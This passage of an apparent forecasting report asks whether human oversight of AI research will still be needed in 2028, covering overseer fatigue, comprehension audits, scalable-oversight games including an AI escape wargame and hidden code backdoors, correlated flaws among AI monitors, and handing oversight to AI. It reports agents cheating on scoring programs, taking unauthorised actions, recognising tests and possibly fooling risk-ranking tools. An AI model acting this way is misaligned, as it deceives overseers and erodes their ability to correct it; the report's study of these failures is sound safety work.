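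The experiment measured what people learned about an unfamiliar tool in one sitting, so it can't show whether an expert who has trained models for ten years loses the ability to spot a bad experiment, or how quickly. It is more relevant to the people who will be reviewing AI research in 2028. Some of them are learning the field now with agents doing most of the coding, and those who have never debugged a training run by hand may not recognize one that is failing.

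Mitchell and colleagues review a wider range of studies in their position paper of August 2026 and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue her own goal, approve the agent's actions and anticipate what could go wrong, while the agent produces text faster than she can read it. People in that position take shortcuts. One study in the review found that experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The second assumption is dangerous because agents may try to trick the programs that score their work, as the agents described earlier did.

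Mitchell and colleagues also warn that careless approvals could affect future models. Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback, so if tired people approve bad work, later models may learn to produce more of it.

Their paper reviews existing studies and reports no new experiment. Some of its evidence comes from settings far from AI research, such as early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI system. The paper supports the direction of the effect better than its size. Nobody has followed researchers at an AI company for a year and tested whether they became worse at finding errors.

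Companies may also be losing some of the ordinary ways people learn from each other. Fortune (2026) reports that several OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours, where they helped researchers solve technical problems, because agents now handle much of that work. Researchers probably get answers sooner, but the teams hear about fewer problems.

### Audits of understanding

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing directly whether people understand the research they are responsible for. In a "comprehension audit", independent auditors choose and study a piece of work, such as a change to a training method. They then question the researchers responsible for about 90 minutes, much like in a doctoral oral exam. The researchers may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. They get little notice, so they can't learn the answers beforehand.

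At least one person on the team must be able to explain each important part of the design, code and process. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because researchers often don't know. If the team can't meet this requirement, the company must stop developing that work and pause the release of any system that depends on it until the team has caught up. Repeated failures could lead the company to withdraw systems it has already released.

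The auditors would check only a sample of projects. If 25 percent of projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits would find at least one failure 99 percent of the time. If 10 percent would fail, 22 audits, the number Bodkin and colleagues suggest for a first trial, would find at least one 90 percent of the time. If only 5 percent would fail, 22 audits would miss the problem about one time in three. Random audits can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding but could easily miss the one team that has lost track of a dangerous project. To find that team, auditors would have to choose some projects based on warning signs, such as a sharp drop in review comments.

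A trial would take two auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours, plus about 150 hours from the company's staff. This excludes the time needed to train the auditors and give them access to the company's systems. At an assumed $200 an hour, the trial would cost $230,000. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, so the trial would cost about as much as one day of agent use by 96 researchers at that rate. Cost is therefore a weak reason not to try it. It would be harder to find auditors who know enough about the newest methods and don't depend on the company for income or access.

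No AI company has tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues admit that a trial that found no gaps in understanding could not show whether the staff understood their work well or the auditors had asked the wrong questions. Passing an audit also doesn't make research safe. A team could explain every part of a new training method and still not notice that an agent had altered a test result. But a team that fails probably can't oversee its agents effectively, and at present a company might not find that out until something goes wrong.

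The prospect of an audit might help even teams that are never audited. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

### Whether selective review is enough

People may not need to read most of what AI systems produce. Programmers stopped writing machine code decades ago, and few ever read what a compiler produces. Chan and colleagues use this comparison to suggest that AI could let people control more complex work at a higher level. But a compiler translates the same program the same way every time and rarely makes errors, while an AI agent has to interpret what its user wants and may pass a test without doing the work.

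Good tools could make selective review much more effective than random sampling. In an invented example, a reviewer has time to read a quarter of the work and catches half of the serious errors in what she reads.

| How she chooses what to read | Serious errors in the quarter she reads | Share of all serious errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 25 percent | 12.5 percent |
| With a good tool that ranks work by risk | 80 percent | 40 percent |
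| With a tool that the agents have learned to fool | 5 percent | 2.5 percent |

With a good tool, the reviewer catches nearly as many errors as the 50 percent she would catch by reading everything. This works best for ordinary mistakes, since nobody is hiding them. In the fact-checking study described earlier, using human verdicts for only the 15 percent of sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest had a similar effect. But if agents make dangerous work look routine, the tool directs the reviewer to the wrong places, and she would do better to choose what to read at random. A sensible company would use both methods, because the random checks also show how well the tool is working.

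Selective review may therefore be enough to catch most errors, provided that reviewers still understand what they read. A tool that picks out the right experiment is little use to someone who can't tell what is wrong with it. Many of the tools would also be AI overseers, which might have the same weaknesses as the agents they watch. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that companies should not accept AI review as a substitute for human understanding until there is a strong safety case for it. That rule is reasonable for now, but it is not evidence that selective review would fail.

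### What forecasters can infer from failing oversight

Thinner reviews are weak evidence that the work no longer needs much review, though people may draw that conclusion. Reviewers would write fewer comments if the code had improved, but also if they had more of it than they could handle. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability that serious errors have become rarer at 50 percent. She thinks a drop in comments is 80 percent likely if they have and, because the volume of code has nearly tripled, 70 percent likely if they haven't. Seeing the drop should then raise her probability that errors have become rarer only from 50 to 53 percent.

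Oversight would still be necessary even if better measurements showed that it was failing. If a company's reviewers find ten of 100 planted errors, when two years earlier they would have found 50, then q in the test p × q × L > c has fallen, but p and L have not. These reviews may no longer be worth their cost, but the company needs effective oversight more urgently than before.

The evidence on review time, comments and skills should therefore lower a forecaster's probability that human oversight will be effective in 2028, but it should hardly change her probability that the work will need oversight. If she uses a single number for both questions, she will become less confident that oversight is needed as oversight becomes less effective.

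Evidence that oversight has become unnecessary would have to come from the work AI systems produce. Chan and colleagues propose that companies count the defects discovered since in past AI-generated code and experiments, and compare work that people reviewed closely with work they hardly reviewed. If the two kinds of work were equally important and had equally few serious defects, that would be a reason to think human review adds little. The comparison would be worthless if the company had looked for defects only in the work that people reviewed.

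## Whether AI systems could do the overseeing instead

Companies already use AI systems to read the work that people don't have time for, and pass on only a small part of it. They could also stop passing on anything. The best argument that this will eventually be safe has four premises:

1. AI systems will become reliably aligned.
2. People will be able to know this.
3. AI overseers will catch the errors that remain.
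4. People will then have nothing to add.

If all four premises are true, safety will no longer require human oversight. Very good AI overseers could make up for imperfect alignment, so the argument can still hold if one premise is weak. But nothing can make up for not knowing whether the systems are aligned or whether the overseers work. Without that knowledge, human oversight is still needed given the evidence, even if safety no longer depends on it. The argument also doesn't address accountability.

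### Reliable alignment

AI systems can now do some alignment research themselves, which is the best reason to expect alignment to improve quickly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix in small open models. The failures included deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would choose a training method, train the model with it for about 30 minutes, and send the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents could build on each other's results.

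A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. This is similar to the "performance gap recovered" in Anthropic's April project. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, so an agent gained little by fixing two benchmarks and neglecting a third. If a method closed 80, 80 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks, the geometric mean would be 40 percent, compared with an ordinary average of 57 percent.

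The best methods reduced all ten failures without significantly harming the general skills that Chen and colleagues tested. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 percent for human researchers.

The agents' advantage over people is less impressive than it sounds, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method and could not test or revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures the researchers worked on, none of their ideas scored above zero without harming general skills. But the agents were cheap. They overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours, when five agents at $4 an hour each would have cost about $130, not counting the computing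 power for training. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. Giving the agents a researcher's idea to start from did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score to 65 percent in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent.

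These results fall well short of reliable alignment. In two of the sycophancy runs, the agents closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, one suspected cause of the unauthorised actions described earlier. They also did not test failures that appear only over days of work or that have no benchmark. People chose the ten failures and how to measure them.

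The strongest objection to the premise is that any such list may omit the most dangerous failures. Failures that take longer to appear would also slow the agents down. If each of the 150 attempts needed a week-long test instead of half an hour of training, five agents would need 30 weeks, and the models they were working on might be out of date by then. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) expects automation to speed up capabilities work more than alignment work, because a program can score code or mathematics much more easily than it can score honesty.

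AI systems will probably become much better aligned in ways that people can measure. Anthropic found no single root cause for its hacking-test incidents, but found that biased reasoning had become less common across its production models over time. The evidence of improvement is much weaker for failures that nobody has anticipated.

### Knowing that a system is aligned

One plan is to establish alignment in small steps. People first confirm that today's agents are not scheming, that is, covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. These agents then help assess the next, slightly more capable generation, which helps assess the one after it. The benchmark results give this plan some support. As the agents' scores rose on the benchmarks they were working on, the models also behaved better in the simulated conversations, so the higher scores reflected real improvement.

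Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it. They point out that somebody has to judge how well a good score on an honesty test predicts honesty in real use, and that people are bad at such judgements. Scientists make similar mistakes but can usually correct them. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and physicists gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory showed it was wrong. But a company that wrongly judges a powerful model to be safe may discover the mistake only when the model does serious harm.

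Training on human feedback can also increase the share of errors that people miss. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in its research and human reviewers notice 80 of them. Training on this feedback removes 90 percent of the errors that reviewers notice and none of the others. The agent now makes 28 errors, and reviewers notice 8 of them. The share they catch has fallen from 80 to 29 percent, although their skill has not changed. Anyone who judged the agent by the errors that reviewers found would think its errors had fallen by 90 percent, when they had fallen by 72 percent.

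AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent designs a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

Even correct results can lead to a false conclusion when they are combined. Suppose an auditor at first thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. She then receives five favourable results, each three times as likely if the model is safe. If the results are independent, the odds that the model is safe become 243 to 1, so she should be 99.6 percent confident. But all five may depend on one assumption, for example that the model did not recognise the tests. In the worst case, they provide no more evidence than a single result, and she should be only 75 percent confident. Agents that share training data and methods are likely to produce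 research with this problem, and it would be harder to spot across many studies.

Anthropic has already had an assessment fail in this way. It admits that its pre-release audits did not detect misalignment as severe as its models showed in the hacking incidents. It has since added a test that gives the model a badly configured task with no permitted solution. This should help catch the same problem in later models, but Anthropic knew to add the test only because of the incidents.

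Lack of knowledge is currently the main weakness in the case for ending human oversight. Researchers could strengthen that case by learning to predict failures. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the failures of past generations of AI systems to forecast those of the next. Forecasts that were right for several generations in a row, including about failures that surprised most experts, would be much better evidence than another set of passed tests.

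### How a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system

An overseer doesn't have to be as capable as the system it watches, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. It can also read the other system's reasoning, run its code in isolation or spend longer on a decision. Researchers call the search for such methods "scalable oversight". *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment in which people answered difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. These people did substantially better than the chatbot alone or people without help.

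Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's success depends on the capability gap between it and its opponent. They had language models play four games in which the overseer tries to stop or see through the opponent. They measured general capability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The scores follow the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point gap means the stronger side should win about ten times out of eleven.

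| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out with other villagers which player is secretly eliminating them | 13.5 percent |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue for opposite ones | 51.7 percent |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program that passes its tests | 10.0 percent |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company over five rounds | 9.4 percent |

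The result for Debate is little better than chance. The success rates fall further as the gap widens.

Each estimate assumes that the overseer uses the best number of steps. Instead of watching a much stronger model directly, a trusted model can check one that is slightly stronger, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed. If the overseer's rating in the game is G and its opponent's is H, its chance of winning one step is

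P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Whether more steps help depends on which side has the advantage in the game. The table below covers two invented games. In both, the gap in general capability is 400 points, and each extra point of general capability adds one point of skill at the game. Against an equally capable opponent, the overseer would have a 400-point advantage in one game and no advantage in the other.

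| Number of steps | Overseer has the advantage | No advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 9 percent |
| 2 | 58 percent | 6 percent |
| 4 | 52 percent | 2 percent |

A chain of overseers helps only if each has a considerable advantage over the model it checks. Even then, too many steps cancel the benefit, because each step adds another chance of failure.

The estimates for the four real games are rough, because Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the results of single games and calculated what a chain would do without running one. They also told the models to deceive, and a trained model that deceives of its own accord may do it differently. The models were much weaker than today's. Encouragingly, stronger models did better at Backdoor Code mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and a working backdoor from a stronger model was no harder to detect. Companies can also choose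 tasks and rules that favour the overseer.

A company that builds one generation after another has to succeed every time. If oversight fails with probability f at each generation and a single failure is permanent, the number of generations until the chance of having stayed in control falls to half is

half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − f)

A failure rate of 5 percent per generation gives a half-life of 13.5 generations. That is more than three years if a new generation arrives every three months, but just over one year if a takeoff shortens the interval to a month.

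Later results have been mixed. The weak-to-strong method from Anthropic's April project worked very well on small models but did not transfer cleanly to larger ones. Jain and colleagues tested a simple form of debate in a fact-checking experiment and found that showing people two opposing AI arguments did not make them more accurate. Bowkis and colleagues write that debate and similar methods offer no good way to combine evidence that shares a hidden assumption.

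AI overseers will probably catch most ordinary errors, especially where a program can check the result. The best objection is that catching deliberate deception by a more capable system is a different task, and the only available estimates for it are poor. Lermen also notes that using AI overseers is circular, because an overseer has to be aligned before anyone can rely on it, and alignment research has not yet worked out how to produce aligned systems.

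### Shared flaws among overseers

A company might hope to make up for weak overseers by using several. Suppose that two AI overseers each miss 10 percent of serious errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error only 1 percent of the time. But suppose that a common flaw, such as a gap in their training data, makes both miss 5 percent of all errors. To reach 10 percent in total, each must also miss about 5.3 percent of the other errors. Then

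P(both miss) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

The two overseers together miss 5.3 percent of errors, more than five times as many as the company would expect if it assumed their mistakes were independent. Adding more overseers with the same flaw hardly helps.

| Number of overseers | Errors that all miss, if independent | Errors that all miss, with the common flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 10 percent |
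| 2 | 1 percent | 5.3 percent |
| 3 | 0.1 percent | 5.01 percent |
| 5 | 0.001 percent | 5.00 percent |

In the automated alignment experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the training methods, a second copy approved the code, and after each run a third confirmed which suspected cases were cheating. It confirmed 39 in 1,601 attempts. If the model has a blind spot for some kind of cheating, all three copies probably share it, and the true number is higher. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

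Using models from different companies would make AI overseers less likely to miss the same errors, and so would combining different methods, such as reading a model's reasoning and measuring activity inside its network. A company can test whether its overseers fail together by planting errors. If it plants 1,000 and each of two overseers misses 100, independent failures would leave about ten errors that both miss. If both miss 53, the overseers share a flaw. As with human reviewers, the test's reliability depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones.

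Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents. Those agents were pursuing a goal, so the finding may not apply to overseers, but it is a reason to test a group of overseers together.

A person who is less accurate than any of the AI overseers can still be valuable if she makes different mistakes from theirs. If she catches half of the errors that both miss, the share that gets through falls from 5.3 to about 2.6 percent. No number of additional overseers with the common flaw could achieve that. But if training has removed the errors that people notice, she might catch only a tenth of the rest, and 4.7 percent would still get through.

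Someone also has to check the AI overseers. If a second AI system does it, the company needs a reason to trust that system too, and adding a third raises the same problem. The checking eventually has to rest on evidence that doesn't depend on the honesty or skill of another unproven AI system. Such evidence can come from a small program that checks mathematical proofs, a measurement of what happened in the real world, or a test of whether the overseer finds errors that people planted. None of this requires a person to watch every task, so people could stop reviewing work that has a trustworthy automatic check. No such check exists for whether a new model is honest, so the evidence on that question still depends on human judgement at some point.

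### Whether people would still add anything

Chess offers the best precedent for people becoming unnecessary. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 and then promoted games in which players could consult a computer. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and programs, two amateurs using three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had programs. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in managing the machines. The advantage of adding a person lasted perhaps a decade, and programs have since improved so much that a person who overrules one usually makes the move worse.

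Chess is an imperfect comparison for AI research, because it has fixed rules and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. But research on other tasks also shows that adding a person often fails to help. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023 and so involved older systems. If the pattern still holds, people should become less useful as AI improves.

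An October 2025 Google DeepMind fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues shows how to avoid this loss. Human verdicts improved the result when the researchers used them only for the 280 sentences where the AI checker was least confident. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time, and the majority vote of human checkers was right 71.3 percent of the time. When the researchers also showed people the search results and quotations that the AI had found, the human majority was right 84.5 percent of the time and overall accuracy rose from 89.3 to 91.3 percent.

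The kind of help made a large difference. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong, because they relied on it too much. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar bias, in which people are more likely to accept an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. In a later round of the fact-checking study, the checkers had more practice and their unaided accuracy was higher. Showing them the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence reduced it. Using people only for the uncertain sentences still helped.

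The same people would have done harm in a different role. If the human majority had decided every sentence, accuracy would have been about seven percentage points lower than with the AI alone. A simple condition separates the two cases. Let w be the share of the AI's verdicts that are wrong, a the share of wrong verdicts that a person corrects, and b the share of right verdicts that she mistakenly overturns. She improves accuracy only if

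a × w > b × (1 − w)

If an AI is wrong 10 percent of the time and a human reviewer corrects half of its mistakes, her review improves accuracy only if she overturns fewer than about 5.6 percent of its correct verdicts. If the AI is wrong only 1 percent of the time and she still corrects half of its mistakes, the limit is about 0.5 percent. As the AI improves, a reviewer whose skill stays the same eventually does more harm than good.

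This condition treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which is wrong for safety. A company loses some time if a person blocks a harmless experiment, but the damage may be permanent if she lets a dangerous one through. The company could let her stop work that the AI has approved, but not let her approve work that the AI has stopped. She might then make the decisions less accurate overall and still make the company safer. She would do harm mainly if delay were dangerous, for example if an AI overseer had to wait for her approval before shutting down an attack that needed to be stopped within seconds.

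| A person tends to improve the result when | A person tends to worsen it when |
|---|---|
| She handles cases where the AI is unsure and she is more accurate | She overrules a more accurate system across the board |
| Her mistakes differ from those of the AI | She sees the AI's verdict first and follows it |
| She can only add a stop, and delay is cheap | An emergency has to wait for her approval |
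| She knows what the users want and the AI does not | She lacks the knowledge to judge the work |

It is quite plausible that people will add nothing to overseeing well-defined tasks with reliable scores. This is least plausible where people decide what the system should aim for or where AI overseers share a flaw. Even there, people would add something only if they could catch what the AI missed.

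### Conditions for handing over oversight

Some researchers have proposed handing safety work to AI systems before anyone can prove them harmless. Bowkis and colleagues criticise a step-by-step plan that draws on proposals by Joshua Clymer, Joe Carlsmith and Jan Leike. In this plan, agents that people have confirmed are not scheming would take over primary responsibility for safety research once they outperform people at every relevant alignment task.

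Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote in 2026, sets broader conditions for deferring to AI systems. The systems must work faithfully for people even on tasks that nobody can check, and they need good judgement on questions where feedback is poor. They must also build successors that are at least as trustworthy as themselves. Greenblatt hopes that systems which start out good enough will correct their remaining faults from one generation to the next, which he calls a "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists, but is unsure how hard it is to reach. Under his plan, a group of people would still have the power to correct the systems and would make the long-term decisions about values.

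| Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Someone has shown that the systems are not scheming | Not met. Audits have missed serious misalignment, and models often recognise tests |
| The systems do faithful work on tasks that people can't check | Not met. Agents still cheat on hard tasks, and nobody can measure their faithfulness on such work directly |
| They have good judgement when feedback is poor | Not met. They did badly on open-ended research and at designing evaluations |
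| They outperform people at every relevant alignment task | Met only for some failures that benchmarks can measure |
| They make their successors more trustworthy | Early evidence from one experiment with Claude Sonnet 5 |
| People can still correct or stop them | Largely met for present systems, untested for much more capable ones |

A company might hand over to AI systems anyway. Redwood Research calls a rushed handover hugely risky, but probably the best option if there is no way to gain more time. Greenblatt suggests using systems only slightly above the minimum capability needed for the work, since more capable ones are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. If the handover starts well, he estimates a more than 90 percent chance that the systems manage the remaining risks, even with a lead of only about a month over outside threats such as rival AI projects. No experiment supports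 that estimate, and it assumes that the hardest part, starting the handover well, has already succeeded.

A company under pressure can sensibly hand over to AI systems despite the danger because the alternatives are worse, so its decision would not show that human oversight had become unnecessary. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions, and treats both as matters of degree. A government might let AI systems automate AI research before the evidence rules out that they are scheming. That would hand over a great deal of trust, even if officials still approved every major decision. Things might turn out well, but people would have relied partly on luck.

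Companies are more likely to hand over oversight one task at a time than all at once. They could start with work that a trustworthy program can check, as long as the agents doing it can't access anything important. An AI overseer might take over reviewing routine code years before anyone could responsibly let it decide whether its own successor is safe to release.

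## How to arrive at a probability and act on it

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether human oversight of month-long AI research projects will still be needed for safety at the end of 2028, given the evidence available then. She can split the question into three conditions that are easier to judge. Oversight stops being needed only if the agents behave as intended, someone can show that they do, and AI overseers cover the errors that remain. She estimates the probability of each condition assuming the earlier ones hold, then multiplies the three probabilities to get the chance that all the conditions are met. Every probability in this worked forecast is illustrative.

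### The forecast in full

No system avoids every mistake, so "behave as intended" here means that agents almost never take serious unauthorised actions on such projects. A cautious forecaster might give this 40 percent and a hopeful one 60 percent. Developers have sharply reduced several known kinds of misbehaviour, but new kinds keep appearing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm while it trains and tests its models. It now thinks the responsible approach is to train its leading models without live internet access.

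The chance of showing that the agents behave as intended might be 30 or 50 percent. OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of use, so companies should be better at arguing that their agents are safe by 2028. However, OpenAI's own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board oversee its reviews, and an independent public body may be harder to convince. The chance that AI overseers catch the remaining errors might be 50 or 70 percent, since they already find many ordinary mistakes but may share the agents' blind spots.

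P(needed given the evidence) = 1 − P(behave as intended) × P(shown) × P(covered)

| | Cautious inputs | Hopeful inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Agents behave as intended | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Someone can show it, if they do | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| AI overseers cover the remaining errors, if both of the above hold | 50 percent | 70 percent |
| All three | 6 percent | 21 percent |
| Human oversight still needed, given the evidence | 94 percent | 79 percent |

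The hopeful forecaster gives each of the three conditions at least an even chance and still ends up nearly 80 percent sure that oversight will be needed. She may be right, since oversight is needed if any one condition is missing. But splitting the question into three may also have produced the high estimate.

### How a chain of probabilities can mislead

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump needed to pass and gave him at best an even chance at each. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's reasoning then implied a 25 percent chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at about 75 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the case to illustrate what he called *the multiple stage fallacy*.

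Multiplying the probabilities is valid if every stage is required and each probability assumes that the earlier stages were passed. People find the second condition hard to meet. When they imagine that Trump has won four stages, they change their view of him much less than they would if they had watched him win. They also prefer middling probabilities, so splitting a claim into more stages makes it look less likely. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the same error, adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

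In debates about AI catastrophe, this mistake usually makes the catastrophe look too unlikely. Here it makes a forecaster too sure that people must stay involved, because the small number at the end of the chain is the chance that oversight is not needed. She could reasonably add the condition that someone can also show the AI overseers work. Three such conditions, at 80 percent each, would raise the cautious forecast from 94 to 97 percent without any new evidence.

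Correlation between the conditions matters more. Suppose she estimated the probability of each condition without assuming that the others held, and that all three depend on how hard alignment is. She thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard.

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents behave as intended | 70 percent | 10 percent | 40 percent |
| Methods exist that can show it | 55 percent | 5 percent | 30 percent |
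| AI overseers cover the remaining errors | 80 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent |
| All three | 30.8 percent | 0.1 percent | 15 percent |

The averages match the cautious inputs, but the chance that all three conditions hold rises from 6 to 15 percent, so the probability that oversight is needed falls from 94 to 85 percent. If she learned that the agents behave as intended, she would be 87.5 percent sure that alignment is easy. She should then raise her probability for the next condition from 30 to 49 percent and, if that condition also holds, her probability for the last one from 50 to 79 percent.

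The need for oversight may also end in other ways. For example, a company might confine its agents so tightly that they couldn't do serious damage even if they tried, and prove that instead. If this has a 5 percent chance of happening when the main route fails, the forecast drops again, to 80 percent. But the forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes a danger in listing alternatives. Ten unlikely routes at 5 percent each, treated as independent, would seem to give a 40 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

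Forecasters can check an estimate by grouping its steps differently and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith multiplied six conditional probabilities and got about a 5 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He got about 5 percent again with only three premises. The agreement is weak support for the estimate because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent. He also warned that using few premises can hide how many things have to happen. His low and high inputs gave answers from about 1 to 40 percent. About a year after publishing the estimate, he revised it to more than 10 percent.

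The width of Carlsmith's range is a better guide than his central figure to what such a chain can establish. The cautious forecaster doesn't know how closely her conditions are linked, so she might settle on 87 percent, halfway between 80 and 94.

### Whether oversight is needed in fact

Whether removing oversight would make outcomes worse doesn't depend on whether anyone can show that the agents behave as intended. Without that condition, the probability that outcomes would be worse is 1 − 0.40 × 0.50, or 80 percent, with the cautious inputs and 58 percent with the hopeful ones.

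| | Cautious inputs | Hopeful inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Needed given the evidence | 94 percent | 79 percent |
| Needed in fact | 80 percent | 58 percent |
| Harmless, but nobody has shown it | 14 percent | 21 percent |

More than a quarter of the hopeful forecaster's 79 percent comes from cases in which the agents would have been harmless even without human oversight. She and the cautious forecaster disagree by 15 points about what the evidence will justify and by 22 points about what the agents will be like, so quoting only the higher figures would hide much of their disagreement.

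The calculation's estimate of the AI overseers' chance of covering the remaining errors still assumes that someone can show the agents' good behaviour. Where nobody can, the overseers are probably weaker too. If their chance were 40 percent in those cases, the cautious figure for need in fact would rise from 80 to 83 percent. Correlation between good behaviour and good overseers has a larger effect in the other direction, lowering need in fact to 71 percent with the easy and hard cases above. Allowing 5 percent for other routes lowers it to 67 percent. Settling halfway again gives about 74 percent.

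### Updating on new evidence

New evidence should change a forecast in proportion to how much better one answer explains it than the other. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

An 80 percent probability that oversight will actually be needed in 2028 means odds of 4 to 1. Suppose an agent doing ordinary research takes a serious unauthorised action with every standard safeguard running. If the forecaster thinks this is twice as likely if oversight will still be needed as if it won't, the odds rise to 8 to 1, or 89 percent. Suppose instead that two generations of models in a row commit almost no violations in tests their developers had never seen. If the forecaster thinks this is half as likely if oversight will still be needed,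 the odds fall to 2 to 1, or 67 percent.

Much of the news about AI should hardly change this forecast. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that OpenAI's internal index of model capabilities has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Models could improve at that pace whether or not they will be safe to run without human oversight, so the likelihood ratio for this evidence is close to 1.

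Other evidence affects only one of the two forecasts. Suppose researchers find a method that reliably detects sabotage planted in a model, and the cautious forecaster raises her probability that someone can show good behaviour from 30 to 45 percent. Her probability that oversight is needed given the evidence then falls from 94 to 91 percent. Her probability that oversight is in fact needed stays at 80 percent, because a better test doesn't change what the agents are like.

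Several incidents with a common cause are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones. Anthropic's four disclosed incidents all occurred in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. If they were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 2, they would raise the odds that oversight will be needed from 4 to 1 (80 percent) to 64 to 1 (98 percent). But once one badly configured test has led to an incident, similar tests are likely to lead to more, whatever the agents of 2028 will be like. If each further incident is 55 percent likely when oversight will be needed and 50 percent likely when it won't, its likelihood ratio is only 1.1. The first incident would then raise the forecast to 89 percent, and the other three together would raise it only to 91 percent.

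Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* illustrates the same mistake with the case of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons died suddenly. At her murder trial, an expert witness took the chance of one cot death in a family like hers, 1 in 8,543, and squared it to get about 1 in 73 million. That would be correct only if nothing the brothers shared, such as their genes or their home, made both deaths more likely. The jury convicted her, and an appeal court overturned the conviction in 2003.

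Before counting another incident as new evidence, a forecaster should ask how much it would have surprised her once she knew what caused the earlier ones. Ten news reports about one attack are still one piece of evidence. The same applies to good news, such as a series of passed tests.

### How long the need lasts

"Oversight stays necessary" is a claim about a period, not a single date. The simplest model gives the need a fixed chance h of ending each year. If oversight is certainly needed today, the chance that the need has lasted without a break for t years is

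P(still needed after t years) = (1 − h)^t

If the chance that oversight stops being necessary is 10 percent each year, the chance that it is still necessary is 73 percent after three years and 59 percent after five. A small annual chance adds up, so a forecaster can be confident about next year and much less confident about the next decade. Forecasters can also use this calculation to check their forecasts for different dates against each other. A forecast of 94 percent that oversight will still be necessary at the end of 2028, two years away, implies an annual chance of about 3 percent that it stops being necessary, and gives 86 percent after five years. A forecast of 79 percent for the same date implies 11 percent a year and gives 55 percent after five.

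Few people know the annual chance that oversight will stop being necessary well enough to use a single value. If that chance is equally likely to be 2 or 18 percent, it still averages 10 percent, but the probability that the need lasts ten years is 48 percent, compared with 35 percent if the chance is known to be 10. In most of the cases where the need lasts that long, the annual chance was low all along. However, the need would end sooner if the annual chance rose over time, as it probably would if alignment research sped up.

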